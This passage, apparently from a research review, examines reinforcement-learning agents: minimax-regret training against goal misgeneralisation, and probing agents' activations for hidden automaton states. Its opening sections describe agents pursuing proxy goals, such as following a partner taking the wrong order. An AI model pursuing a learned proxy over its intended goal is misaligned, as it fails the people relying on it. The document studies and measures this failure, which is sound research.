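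Longer training also helped a little. When 0.1% of the levels in the dish maze were distinguishing levels, ordinary training gradually overcame the proxy after 200 million steps. When they were rarer, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not match what most of the minimax-regret methods achieved in 200 million. This fits the theory, since longer training should bring the agent closer to the best return and leave it less room to pursue a proxy.

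The minimax-regret methods keep a collection of levels on which the agent's regret seems high and train on them repeatedly. One of these methods, ACCEL, also edits the levels to make similar ones. In Cheese in the Corner, all the minimax-regret methods worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing, a tenth of what ordinary training needed. ACCEL with exact regret calculations was robust in all three mazes at every positive percentage tested, down to 0.001%. The extra search lengthened runs in the two cheese mazes from about 40 minutes to about 80.

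But calculating regret exactly requires the best possible return on each level, which is rarely available outside a toy problem. The practical alternative is to estimate it with the highest return the agent has obtained on that level. In the Keys and Chests maze, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training. When chests are scarce, the agent seldom gets a high return by luck, so the estimate is too low and the level appears to have little regret.

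The methods also failed when distinguishing levels were very rare or absent, because the adversary had few or none to select. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could move walls but could not separate the cheese from the corner or the dish. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that separated them, ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralisation even with no distinguishing levels in the original mixture. The designer doesn't have to know the proxy in advance, but the adversary must be able to produce a level that exposes it. Some trained agents also failed when the cheese was in particular positions.

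### Knowledge that an agent doesn't use

Moving the reward can show which cue guides an agent's actions. If the agent follows the wall when a coin and a wall are in different places, and does equally well when the coin is invisible, the coin is not guiding it. This evidence is causal because the experimenters changed the cue themselves and compared the results with a baseline.

Running past the coin does not show whether the network registered it, because an agent with a precise but unused record of the coin's position would behave the same way as an agent with no record. Since the coin is visible on the screen throughout, standard CoinRun tests which of several visible cues an agent follows, rather than whether it can infer something hidden.

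Shah and colleagues describe a case with a real hidden state. An agent in a three-dimensional world must visit coloured spheres in a secret order, gaining reward for each correct visit and losing it for each wrong one. In training, an expert partner often visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it and to remember the order if the partner disappeared. The experimenters then introduced a partner that always took a wrong order. The agent followed it anyway and did much worse than a random policy.

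Its latest reward was part of its input, so it had the evidence it needed to detect the mistake. Perhaps it never learned to infer from a penalty that the order was wrong. Or perhaps its activations did contain that information, but its policy had no response to it because following the partner had always worked. Its path is consistent with either explanation. (When the experimenters turned its view upside down, it just got stuck, which was a failure of capability and not of its goal.)

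Latent learning suggests giving the agent a reason to use what it may already know and seeing how quickly its behaviour changes. Shah and colleagues use a similar idea in their definition of goal misgeneralisation, which requires that the agent be capable of the intended goal in the new setting. They count it as capable if it needs only a little tuning to perform well, compared with learning from scratch. But the agent can also gain new information during tuning. If it quickly learns to collect displaced coins, it may have represented them all along, or it may have good general vision and have learned about coins during the tuning. If it learns slowly, it may still have had the information but been unable to connect it to its actions.

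Examining the activations before any retraining avoids this problem.

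## How does a hidden automaton let reward and state be measured separately?

An experimenter needs to know the hidden state at every step to look for it in an agent's activations, and needs to know how much reward was available to judge the agent's reward fairly. Most environments don't provide either piece of information. Allchin obtains both by building each task around a finite automaton, a machine that is always in one of a few states and moves between them according to a fixed table.

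The machine reads symbols one at a time from a small alphabet, often just 0 and 1. Whenever it reads a symbol a in a state q, it moves to the state δ(q, a), where δ is its transition rule. Some states are accepting, meaning that finishing there counts as success. The five-page form could be written as an automaton with 32 states, one for each possible set of saved pages, and only the state with all five saved would be accepting. Allchin's 15 main tasks have between 2 and 20 states.

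Each episode begins with the machine in a fixed start state. At each step, the agent chooses the next symbol with probability c, usually 0.5, and otherwise the environment picks one at random. The machine reads the symbol and changes state. The agent sees every symbol but never the state. It receives a reward only after the last symbol, 1 if the machine is in an accepting state and 0 if it is not.

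The agent sees every symbol, so anyone who knows the start state and the transition rule can replay the symbols to find the current state. The belief state therefore always puts a probability of 1 on a single state. In *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, Murjani and Patel (2026) study a broader family of tasks with this property, called regular decision processes. They place the family between tasks in which the agent sees the whole state and partially observed tasks in general.

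So if a probe can't find the state, missing information is not the reason. The agent still has to learn the transition rule. But the basic task leaves out the noise and gaps in the evidence that make many real hidden states hard to infer, even with perfect memory.

### The best possible score

Since the machine is known, one can calculate the best success rate that any policy could reach. Let V(q, n) be the best chance of success when the machine is in state q and n symbols remain. With none left, V(q, 0) is 1 if q is accepting and 0 otherwise. Before that,

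V(q, n) = c · max V(δ(q, a), n − 1) + (1 − c) · mean V(δ(q, a), n − 1),

where the maximum and the mean are over the symbols a. The first term covers the case in which the agent chooses the best symbol, and the second the case in which the environment picks one at random. The calculation starts at the end of the episode and works backwards. For a machine with 20 states and 10 symbols, a 32-step episode takes only 6,400 look-ups.

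In the parity task, the machine has two states, which record whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. Reading a 1 switches the state, reading a 0 leaves it unchanged, and "even" is the accepting state. Suppose one symbol remains and the agent controls each step with probability c = 0.5. From either state, one of the two symbols leads to success. The agent can choose that symbol if it controls the step, and otherwise the chance of success is 0.5. Both states therefore have a value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. With two symbols left, every choice leads to a state with a value of 0.75, so the value is still 0.75, and the same holds back to the start. Random play succeeds half the time, which is 0.50/0.75, or about 0.67, of the optimum.

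Suppose a machine accepts if the last symbol is 0. The agent always succeeds if it controls the final step and succeeds half the time if it doesn't, so the optimum is again 0.75. Random play again gets 0.50, for a normalised score of 0.67. But an agent can play this task perfectly without memory, by choosing 0 whenever it can. In parity, the correct final symbol depends on every symbol so far, and misremembering one of them reverses the answer.

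The calculation also shows that the state matters only at the final step of a parity episode, and only if the agent controls that step. Before then, both states have the same value, so no choice is better than any other. An agent that always plays 0 is certain to succeed if it controls every step, and succeeds half the time otherwise. Its success rate is therefore 0.53 in episodes of four symbols and almost exactly 0.50 in episodes of 32.

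On other machines, the state matters earlier. Allchin's counting tasks treat the symbols as the digits of a binary number and test whether the number is divisible by some k. The state is the remainder so far, and reading the digit a changes it from r to (2r + a) mod k. For k = 5 and c = 0.5, the recursion gives these values.

| Symbols left | Remainder 0 | Remainder 1 | Remainder 2 | Remainder 3 | Remainder 4 |
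|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

With two symbols left and a remainder of 1, the agent should play 0, because playing 1 leaves a remainder of 3 with one symbol left, and it can't succeed from there. If the remainder is 3 with two symbols left, it should play 1. An agent that doesn't know the remainder at this point will often make success impossible before the last step. In an episode of eight symbols, the best possible success rate is 0.55, compared with 0.20 for random play.

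### Judging the reward

Dividing an agent's success rate by this optimum keeps the agent from looking bad just because its task is hard. On the divisibility task, for example, a success rate of 0.55 is perfect play. But Allchin's cut-off of 0.85 is stricter on some machines than on others, because random play starts from a different level on each. In parity, the cut-off corresponds to a success rate of 0.64, which is 55% of the way from random play to the optimum. In the eight-symbol divisibility task, the cut-off is 76% of the way. One remedy is to set the score of random play to zero, and Allchin also reports results on such a scale.

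Pleiss, Schmidt and Schiffer (2026), in *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar adjustment in a different kind of artificial task. They first generate the optimal policy, then reward the agent according to how closely its actions match it. An agent that always chooses the middle of the range would average a similarity of 0.75, so they rescale the reward to make 0.75 count as zero. Their method shows exactly how far the agent falls short of optimal at every step, even for very complex policies. The drawback is that the reward measures resemblance to a hidden rule, whereas Allchin's agents succeed or fail at a task that exists independently of any policy.

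Rescaling helps little if random play is almost optimal. On a machine that accepts any sequence containing a 0, ten random symbols succeed 99.9% of the time, so learning can hardly improve the score. Allchin filters such machines out of his random collection, but the filter does not check whether a task needs memory. Parity and "last symbol is 0" have identical scores for random and optimal play, so no filter based on those two scores could accept one task and reject the other.

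*Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter requirement, that a task be memory improvable. This means that agents do better when they receive more information about the state, with other factors roughly equal. Long parity episodes would meet this requirement, because seeing the state would raise the success rate of an agent without memory from about 0.50 to 0.75. "Last symbol is 0" would not, because the agent can already reach 0.75 without seeing the state.

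The condition about other factors is hard to meet in more realistic tasks. When Tao and colleagues hid the velocities of two simulated walking robots, recurrent agents that saw only positions outperformed memoryless agents that saw everything, so something other than missing information was limiting the memoryless agents. *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL* (2025) raises the same problem about tasks made by masking or adding noise to existing ones, and recommends building tasks whose memory demand is fixed in advance.

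If the automaton is known, one can measure that demand directly. Allchin calculates a finite-memory ceiling, the best score available to a policy that sees only the last m symbols. He does this for divisibility by seven, with eight-symbol episodes in which the agent controls 80% of the steps. Random play gets 0.18 of the optimal reward, and policies that see the last one, two and four symbols can get at most 0.71, 0.76 and 0.96. A normalised reward of 0.85 would therefore show that an agent uses more than the last two symbols, but not that it tracks the remainder. Ruling out a four-symbol memory would require the agent to stay above 0.96, which takes many test episodes to establish.

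### Reading the state

The probe provides evidence about the hidden state that reward can't, as long as its training and test data come from different episodes. If Allchin had split individual steps at random, neighbouring steps with nearly identical activations would have appeared in both sets, and the probe could have scored well by matching test steps to their near-duplicates in the training data.

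The probe gap alone is hard to compare between agents, because an agent's behaviour changes how often each state occurs. Suppose two agents both play parity perfectly. One corrects the count whenever it is in control, so the count is even 75% of the time and a probe can beat always guessing "even" by at most 0.25. The other plays at random until the final step, so the count is even half the time and the largest possible gap is 0.50. Recovery divides the gap by its largest possible value, so a gap of 0.20 is a recovery of 0.8 for the first agent and 0.4 for the second. Allchin applies his cut-off of 0.5 to recovery because it is comparable between agents.

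A network that passes the supervised capacity check can represent the state, but a network that fails might also be able to, because it may have had too few labelled examples. For a 20-state machine that checks barcode numbers, the network needed 104,000 labelled examples, ten times the usual number, before its accuracy levelled off at 1.0.

Neither the probe nor the capacity check shows whether the agent uses the information it holds. Lafuente-Mercado, Rus and Rusch (2025), in *Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range*, measure this use without needing to know the hidden state. They calculate how sensitive a policy's outputs are to each earlier observation, then average how many steps ago each one occurred, weighted by that sensitivity. For a policy that copies the observation from k steps ago, the result is exactly k.

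They checked the measure by rebuilding each agent's memory from only its most recent observations and seeing how much return the agent lost. In a pole-balancing task that needs almost no memory, agents did worse with only a single observation, probably because they had learned to rely on slightly older ones. An agent may therefore depend on history that its task doesn't require. The measure gives only a distance in time, so it could show that a parity agent responds to old symbols, but not that it has counted them correctly.

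### Perception gap, planning gap or solved

Allchin applies the recovery cut-off of 0.5 first. Of the machines that pass it, he counts those that also pass the reward cut-off as solved and the rest as planning gaps.

Suppose agents on the parity machine succeed 55% of the time, a normalised reward of 0.73. With this same reward, agents with a recovery of 0.9 have a planning gap, and agents with a recovery of 0.1 have a perception gap. If the success rate of the agents with 0.9 recovery rose to 72%, a normalised reward of 0.96, the machine would count as solved.

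"Solved" does not imply that the agent has a long memory. In the "last symbol is 0" task, the state is simply the symbol that the network has just received, so a probe should find it easily. The labels also describe averages over several training runs. If three agents have a recovery of 0.8 and two have a recovery of 0, the average is 0.48 and the machine has a perception gap, even though most of its agents learned the state. (How much the labels depend on the exact cut-offs is a separate problem.)

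### Control, length and a single reward

The agent needs memory in parity because it chooses only some of the symbols and the rest are random. If it chose every symbol, it could always succeed by playing 0, and if it chose none, random play would be as good as any other strategy. The best possible success rate is (1 + c)/2. Setting c = 0.5 gives the agent some influence while ensuring that long episodes nearly always contain random symbols to track.

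The influence that remains varies between machines. Allchin measures it by control leverage, the possible improvement over random play with partial control divided by that with full control. For parity, this is 0.25/0.50, or 0.50. In 32-symbol episodes, it ranges from 0.27 for a machine that accepts sequences ending in 1000 to 0.71 for one modelled on a software workflow. The random symbols only crudely represent disturbances in real work, because a website or another person seldom picks among all possible actions with equal probability.

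Training episodes have between 4 and 32 symbols, and a further test uses between 65 and 128. Short episodes make it easier for the agent to succeed by chance, but they also make limited strategies look better. For example, a network that sees only the last eight symbols sees the whole history in an episode of eight. The longer test helps expose such strategies because a correct transition rule works for any number of steps, while a strategy suited to short sequences may fail on longer ones. Failing the test is weaker evidence than passing it, since a recurrent network may have learned the right rule only approximately and accumulated small errors over a hundred steps.

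Giving the reward only at the end keeps it from revealing the state along the way. If the parity task gave a reward of 1 after every step with an even count, the agent could infer the current state from each reward and would never have to remember more than the latest reward. But giving the reward only at the end also gives the agent less guidance about which choices helped, so learning becomes harder for reasons unrelated to memory.

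*When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (2023) shows that the difficulty of remembering a cue can be separated from the difficulty of learning which action led to a later reward. In its passive T-maze, the agent sees a cue at the start of a corridor and must remember it to choose the correct turn at the far end. Immediate penalties for wasted steps show which moves are bad, so the task tests only memory. In the active version, the agent must first step away from the corridor to see the cue, and that step leads to a reward only at the end. The agent must therefore also learn that this early step made the later reward possible.

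By this standard, playing the parity task perfectly requires a long memory, but only the final choice affects the reward. In the divisibility task, earlier choices matter too, so an agent could score low because it forgot the remainder or because it failed to work out which choices helped. Telling these apart requires the probe.

An experimenter who writes the machine in advance knows the correct answers for the probe. One who infers the machine from records of behaviour could get it wrong even with unlimited data. Murjani and Patel prove this with another T-maze, in which an agent can wait or run. Running reveals whether the maze has stored the first cue, while waiting produces only coin flips. If the agent always waits, its records fit a maze with memory and one without equally well, even though it has visited both states in which the first maze stores a cue. Outside the laboratory, where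 nobody has the true transition table, one well-chosen experiment may be more informative than any number of such records.

### How many runs, and what to predict beforehand

Two agents trained the same way can turn out differently because their networks start from different random numbers, set by a seed. Allchin therefore trained five agents on each random machine. In the first version of his paper, 120 of the 153 machines had only three agents each.

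Results from other tasks suggest that this change was worthwhile. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained agents with 20 seeds on eight simulated-robot tasks and calculated how uncertain the average score would have been with fewer seeds. On average, the 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. Small samples can also make results look more certain than they are. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree.

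Five seeds are still few for comparing methods. In a simulation for one noisy task, *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) estimates that a test with five seeds would detect a 1.5-fold difference only 33% of the time, compared with 69% for ten seeds and 84% for fifteen. *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking, concludes that reliably finding the best algorithm for a task can take hundreds or thousands of seeds. It instead recommends experiments that test explanations of an algorithm's behaviour.

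The main counts in Allchin's study draw on 765 agents, so chance errors in the labels of individual machines partly cancel out. A claim about one machine rests on only five agents and deserves more caution.

When probes of his weakly trained agents did no better than guessing, he wrote down two possible explanations and a prediction from each before testing them. If the learner was too weak, replacing A2C with PPO should raise the probe gap. If the problem was having only one reward at the end, changing how the algorithm credits that reward to earlier actions should raise the gap, even with the same learner. He then tested every combination of the two learners and two ways of assigning credit, using two networks and two tasks. The choice of learner mattered more, so he abandoned his earlier view that training on a single final reward could not teach the state.

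Before training any agents, he used only the random machines' transition tables to predict which machines would be hard. Part of that prediction, a threshold based on control leverage, failed on the new machines. If he had chosen the threshold afterwards, he could have adjusted it to fit them. The rules and hypotheses appear in the paper itself, so readers have to rely on its account that the predictions came before the training.

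## How closely do reward and state learning go together?

Allchin's first agents learned neither the tasks nor the hidden states. On parity, agents trained with A2C, his deliberately weak learner, earned 0.66 of the best possible reward, about the same as the 0.67 from random play. Linear probes for the hidden state did no better than guessing for every kind of network he used. The GRU had the capacity to track the state, since it did so perfectly when he trained it on the correct answers.

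### A stronger learner or better credit?

He hypothesised in advance that the cause was either the weakness of A2C or the way the algorithm assigns credit for the single final reward to earlier actions. He planned to favour the first hypothesis if PPO substantially raised the probe gap with credit assignment held fixed, and the second if changing credit assignment did so with the learner held fixed. He set no threshold for a substantial rise.

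Broadcast credit gives every action the full final reward, while discounted credit gives earlier actions less. With a discount factor of 0.99, success in a 32-symbol episode counts as 1 for the last action and 0.73 for the first. The table shows the GRU's oracle-normalised reward and probe gap, averaged over five training runs, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Learner and credit | Parity: reward | Parity: probe gap | Divisibility by three: reward | Divisibility by three: probe gap |
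|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C, broadcast | 0.66 ± 0.04 | 0.01 ± 0.00 | 0.51 ± 0.02 | 0.02 ± 0.01 |
| A2C, discounted | 0.65 ± 0.07 | 0.02 ± 0.01 | 0.66 ± 0.18 | 0.15 ± 0.12 |
| PPO, broadcast | 0.79 ± 0.14 | 0.13 ± 0.09 | 0.96 ± 0.08 | 0.34 ± 0.01 |
| PPO, discounted | 0.80 ± 0.11 | 0.20 ± 0.11 | 0.80 ± 0.18 | 0.21 ± 0.12 |
| Random play | 0.67 | | 0.48 | |

PPO raised the probe gap in all four comparisons, by 0.17 on average. Discounting raised it in three and lowered it in one, for an average gain of 0.02. By Allchin's rule, this favours the first hypothesis. But with A2C on divisibility by three, discounting alone raised the gap from 0.02 to 0.15, and switching to PPO then added only 0.06.

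It is also unclear which part of PPO made the difference. Huang, Kanervisto and colleagues (2022) showed in *A2C is a special case of PPO* that A2C is PPO with certain settings. If PPO makes only one pass over each batch, the policy has not yet moved away from the one that collected the data, so clipping has no effect. They matched the remaining settings, trained both algorithms on a pole-balancing task for 3,000 steps, and got identical networks. Comparing A2C with PPO therefore changes several settings at once.

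One of those settings is itself a way of assigning credit. PPO usually grades the action at step t by

Σ (γλ)ᵏ δ(t + k),

where the sum runs over the current and later steps, k is the number of steps since the action, and δ is the surprise at each step, meaning the reward plus the change in the critic's (discounted) estimate of what is still to come. Allchin sets λ to 0.95. Without discounting, the surprise at the end of a 32-symbol episode then has a weight of only 0.20 in the grade of the first action. His A2C effectively sets λ to 1, which gives that surprise full weight. The two learners therefore divide credit more differently than the two credit schemes do, so the experiment can't show that credit matters less than the learner. It does show that a single final reward can teach a network at least part of a hidden state.

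Reward and state knowledge rose together in this experiment. On divisibility by three, ranking the four combinations by reward gives the same order as ranking them by probe gap. On parity, both measures stayed at chance with A2C and rose partway with PPO.

The supervised GRU had higher probe gaps, about 0.46 on parity and 0.60 on divisibility by three, but these were measured on random play, where a probe has more room to beat guessing. Agents that also learned to predict the true state during training are a fairer reference, and their gaps were 0.28 on parity and 0.36 on divisibility by three. By this standard, PPO with broadcast credit learned nearly all of the state on divisibility by three, while the best parity result reached about 70% of the reference gap.

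With PPO, the GRU also did better than other networks on long episodes. On divisibility by three with 65 to 128 symbols, it still earned 0.75 (± 0.20). A network that sees only the last eight symbols earned 0.55, and a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, earned 0.49, about the same as random play.

### Five times the training

To test whether A2C needed more training, Allchin trained ten agents on each task for 30,000 updates, five times the original number, or 960,000 episodes per agent. On divisibility by three, the average reward rose from 0.51 to 0.95 and the probe gap from 0.02 to 0.34, about what PPO had achieved with broadcast credit. A2C had therefore failed on this task earlier because it had too little training. On parity, the reward stayed at 0.67 and the probe gap at 0.02.

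At the original budget, A2C seemed unable to learn either task, but a longer run showed that it could learn one of them. It might also learn parity with a much longer run, though there was no sign of this in the first 30,000 updates. PPO made some progress on parity with far fewer episodes, so the task is not impossible to learn from a final reward.

PPO seems to benefit from more data too. In the comparison above, which used 32 episodes per update, PPO with discounted credit earned 0.80 on divisibility by three, with a probe gap of 0.21. In later runs with 64 episodes per update, it earned 0.94, with a gap of 0.36. Some of that difference may be chance, since the 32-episode runs varied widely.

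### Rewards for progress

An experimenter can also reward the agent for making progress during the episode. A careless bonus creates a new shortcut. If the online form paid a point for every saved page, an agent could save a page, clear it and save it again for ever. Potential-based shaping prevents this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

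to the reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′. If the potential is the number of saved pages and γ is 1, saving a page earns a point and clearing it loses one, so the cycle gains nothing.

*TACO* (2026), a paper on training agents to use tools, gives a short proof that such bonuses don't change which policies are best. Each state's potential is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves. If the final state has a potential of zero, everything cancels over an episode except the starting state's potential, so every policy's return from that start shifts by the same amount. *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019) attributes the theorem to Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) and adds that no other form of bonus for moving between states carries the same guarantee. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that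 the potential can still affect how fast an agent learns.

Allchin used the oracle's value of each state as its potential. In divisibility by five, for example, a remainder of 1 with two symbols left has a value of 0.56. Playing 0 leads to a remainder of 2, which has a value of 0.75, so without discounting the agent immediately gets a bonus of 0.19. Playing 1 leads to a remainder of 3, from which success is impossible, so the agent loses 0.56. Without the bonus, the agent would learn only at the end that it had failed, and not which action caused the failure.

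With these bonuses, the probe gap reached 0.30 on parity and 0.35 on divisibility by three, close to the gaps of the agents that learned to predict the true state. Only someone who knows the hidden state can calculate the bonuses, so they are useful for diagnosing the problem but are not a practical remedy. The result suggests that poor credit assignment was part of the difficulty, which gives some support to the hypothesis that Allchin rejected.

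The evidence for this is not strong. Ordinary PPO with the larger batches reached 0.36 on divisibility by three without bonuses. On parity, both states have the same value until the last symbol, so until then a bonus calculated from that value carries no information about the count. The better result on parity probably has another cause, perhaps a difference in batch size or luck over five runs.

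### Larger counters

The next experiment used a larger hidden state. Allchin trained PPO agents to make a binary number divisible by k, for six values of k. The last column of the table shows their probe gap divided by the probe gap of agents that also learned to predict the true state.

| k | Reward | Probe gap | Share of reference gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.97 ± 0.03 | 0.26 ± 0.01 | 0.83 |
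| 3 | 0.94 ± 0.02 | 0.36 ± 0.03 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.72 ± 0.25 | 0.24 ± 0.16 | 0.52 |
| 7 | 0.65 ± 0.27 | 0.30 ± 0.16 | 0.61 |
| 9 | 0.75 ± 0.17 | 0.33 ± 0.09 | 0.55 |
| 11 | 0.46 ± 0.13 | 0.19 ± 0.07 | 0.31 |

The k = 2 task in the first row only tests whether the last symbol is 0, since a binary number is even if its last digit is 0. It needs almost no memory and shouldn't be confused with parity. Its probe gap looks small because an agent that plays 0 whenever it can makes 0 the latest symbol 75% of the time, so a probe can beat guessing by only about 0.25. A gap of 0.26 therefore means that the probe decodes the state almost perfectly.

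The share of the reference gap fell from 0.99 at k = 3 to 0.52 at k = 5, rose slightly, then fell to 0.31 at k = 11. The intervals at k = 5, 7 and 9 overlap so much that the order of those three values may be due to chance. The intervals are wide because results varied widely between runs on the same task, so an average gap of 0.24 may not describe any of the five agents well.

Reward fell along with state knowledge, to 0.46 at k = 11, where random play earns about 0.23. Agents that also learned to predict the true state earned 0.89 at k = 11, a gain of 0.43, compared with a gain of only 0.03 at k = 3. Agents could therefore learn to control the larger counters, but the ordinary agents seem to have lacked knowledge of the remainder.

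### The same link with another learner

Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, found a similar relationship with a different learner and measure. They trained five kinds of recurrent network by Q-learning, which estimates the return from each possible action and picks the action with the highest estimate. During training, they repeatedly estimated the mutual information between the networks' activations and the belief state (how many bits one reveals about the other).

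Three of the five tasks were passive T-mazes, where a cue at the start shows which way a treasure lies. In the other two, the agent had to find its way up a mountain using noisy altitude readings. Agents with more information about the belief state tended to earn higher returns. The correlations ranged from 0.53 to 0.82, and the rank correlations from 0.30 to 0.67.

These correlations combine measurements from different stages of training, and almost anything that increases with training would correlate with return. Comparing networks after the same amount of training is more convincing. In the T-maze with a 50-step corridor, the kinds of network with higher returns also had more information about the belief state.

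No network with less than 5 bits of information reached the best return in that maze. But the maze has 102 states (51 positions with two possible treasure locations each), so knowing the state completely takes 6.67 bits, of which 5.67 identify the position and only one identifies the treasure's location. An agent that knew only its exact position could therefore have more than 5 bits and still have to guess which way to turn.

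Lambrechts and colleagues also added variables that drifted at random and had no effect on the reward. As training went on, the activations held more information about the useful variables and less about the useless ones. In the T-maze, this continued long after the agents had found the best policy. This supports one side of the argument about Othello-playing networks, since training on reward gradually removed information that didn't affect the agent's actions.

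### The same score, different failures

Reward was a fair guide to state knowledge among agents on the same task, but much less useful between tasks. Allchin compared the probe gap across his tasks with two signals visible to an outside observer: the shortfall in reward and the drop in reward on longer episodes. The rank correlations were −0.29 and −0.25, where −1 would have meant that the tasks with the worst scores always had the least readable states.

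He concludes that reward and state learning are "only weakly related" under sparse reward. That fits the differences between his tasks, but not those between agents on divisibility by three, where the two measures rose together. With about 15 tasks, the correlations are also very imprecise. A rough 95% interval for the first correlation runs from −0.7 to 0.3, so the true relationship could be fairly strong or absent. The largest possible probe gap also varies by task, which makes raw gaps harder to compare.

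Among the nine tasks where reward fell at least 0.25 short of the optimum, probe gaps ranged from 0.03 to 0.65.

In "ends with 1000", the agent succeeds if the last four symbols are 1000. PPO agents earned only 0.41 of the best possible reward, but the probe gap was 0.62. The machine has five states, so the most common one occurs at least a fifth of the time and the probe gap cannot exceed 0.80. Recovery was therefore at least 0.78, which makes this a planning gap.

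The barcode task had the lowest probe gap of the nine tasks, at 0.03. Its machine reads digits and accepts them if they satisfy the product-barcode checksum, which requires a weighted sum of the digits to be a multiple of ten. The reward was 0.82 short of the optimum. This is a perception gap, because the same network could represent all 20 states after enough supervised training.

Random play would earn 0.20 on "ends with 1000" and 0.18 on the barcode task, so the barcode agents did no better than chance, while the "ends with 1000" agents had learned something. Divisibility by 11 is a closer match for "ends with 1000", because agents on both tasks earned about twice as much as random play and less than half of the optimum. Their scores would not have distinguished the two tasks, but the probe could recover most of the state on one, while its gap on the other was less than a third of the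 reference.

The distinction matters because the agents need different help. The best policy for "ends with 1000" doesn't require the hidden state. The agent can see how many symbols remain, so whenever it is in control it can play 1 with four symbols left and 0 after that. Each of the last four symbols is then right 75% of the time, so the success rate is 0.75⁴, or about 0.32, which is the best possible. The state is easy to read because it depends only on the last four symbols, which the network has just received. These agents had not learned the right timing. More practice at the end of an episode might fix that, but teaching them more about the state would not do so directly.

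At the last step of the barcode task, only one of the ten digits makes the total valid, and the agent can't tell which without knowing the running total. Practice at choosing digits helps little until the network tracks that total, so the first thing to improve is what it learns about the state. In the form example, an agent that knows page three is missing but submits anyway needs practice in going back, while one that has lost track of the pages needs a clearer signal of which ones the site has saved.

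Allchin points out that better state learning and better policy training can each help with either failure. Even when the state is readable, it may not influence the agent's choices. When he edited the activations of agents on a similar task, "ends with 101", the edits clearly influenced the actions in only three of five training runs.

### Skilled agents that don't know the state

Failure at both reward and state learning was the most common outcome on the random machines, and high reward without a readable state was rare. On the 106 machines with a perception gap, the median reward was only 0.48.

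Allchin asks whether an agent that earns reward has learned the hidden state or only a shortcut. The results give little evidence that agents do well without learning the state, since most of the agents that had not learned it did not do well either.

But his tasks allowed few shortcuts. Shortcuts may earn a high reward much more often in more predictable environments, such as CoinRun's training levels.

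## Which tasks make the hidden state hard to learn from reward?

The number of hidden states is a poor guide to difficulty. Parity has only two, yet Allchin's PPO agents learned it only partially. The agents had little trouble with a four-state machine that accepts any sequence without three 0s in a row, or with a six-state model of a software workflow. The need for long memory doesn't explain the difference either, because the agents also solved a task in which a single event sets a switch that stays set for the rest of the episode.

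Parity differs from these tasks in its transition table, which gives the next state for every current state and symbol. Here it is beside the table for "last symbol is 0".

| Task | Current state | Next state after a 0 | Next state after a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Even | Even | Odd |
| Parity | Odd | Odd | Even |
| Last symbol is 0 | Last was 0 | Last was 0 | Last was 1 |
| Last symbol is 0 | Last was 1 | Last was 0 | Last was 1 |

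In parity, a 0 leaves the state unchanged and a 1 switches it to the other state. No symbol sends both states to the same state, and a machine with this property is called a permutation automaton. In the other task, a 0 sends both states to "last was 0", so the machine keeps no record of its previous state.

If two histories leave the parity machine in different states, adding the same symbols to both will never bring it to the same state. The agent therefore has to keep a running count, and if it miscounts one symbol, it will be wrong about the state until a second mistake cancels the first. In the "last symbol is 0" task, the next symbol corrects any mistake.

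The online form is closer to the second task. Successfully saving page three leads to the same state whether or not the page was already saved. A checkbox that toggles with each click, by contrast, is a parity machine, and an agent that loses count of its clicks can't work out whether the box is ticked.

After reading the digit a, the counting tasks replace the remainder r with 2r + a, modulo the divisor. With an odd divisor, reading the same digit always takes different remainders to different remainders, so the machine is a permutation automaton. With a divisor of two, the new remainder depends only on the last digit, which is why that task was so easy.

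A machine can also lie between these extremes. *Short Synchronizing Words for Random Automata* (2022) studies reset words, sequences that bring a machine to the same state wherever it started. In the "ends with 1000" task, a single 1 is a reset word. A permutation automaton with more than one state has no reset word, because its symbols never merge states. The machine for divisibility by six has none either. It merges remainders 0 and 3, but it never merges states that differ in their remainder after division by three, so an agent must still keep track of that remainder throughout the input.

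Recurrent networks can learn permutation automata if they receive enough information. *Improved state mixing in higher-order and block diagonal linear recurrent networks* (2026) tested networks on sequences of shuffles, with the correct arrangement as a label after every shuffle. An LSTM, a recurrent network similar to the GRU, solved the task for up to five objects, which have 120 possible arrangements. The task can become much harder with fewer labels. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026), transformers could follow variables through swaps in Python code only if they received dense information about the state during training, and a single reward at the end of an episode provides far less information than that.

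### Why early actions get little credit

Suppose the agent plays a 1 early in a parity episode and the environment later adds a random symbol. Playing a 0 instead would have reversed the final parity, so the agent's choice still affects the final state. But the random symbol makes "even" and "odd" equally likely whichever symbol the agent played, so if the agent doesn't react to what follows, it succeeds half the time either way. Over many episodes, the reward therefore contains no information about whether the early 1 was a good choice.

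Allchin turns this into a limit on the policy gradient, the average adjustment that training makes to the network. Let d be the difference between the success rates of the best and worst symbols the agent could play at some step. He proves that the step contributes at most Bd/2 to the gradient, where B is an upper bound on the average size of ∇ log π, the direction that makes an action more likely. Only differences in success rate matter, because raising the probability of one action lowers the probability of the others. If every symbol leads to success equally often, the adjustments cancel out on average.

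He then shows how quickly d shrinks. On a permutation automaton, each random symbol multiplies the differences between states by at most some factor s. For parity s is 0, because one random symbol removes the difference completely, and for divisibility by five it is about 0.81. The agent controls each step with probability c, and its own later choices may not shrink the differences at all. The average factor per step is therefore c + (1 − c)s. For an action with k steps still to come, on a machine with Q states, the contribution to the gradient is at most

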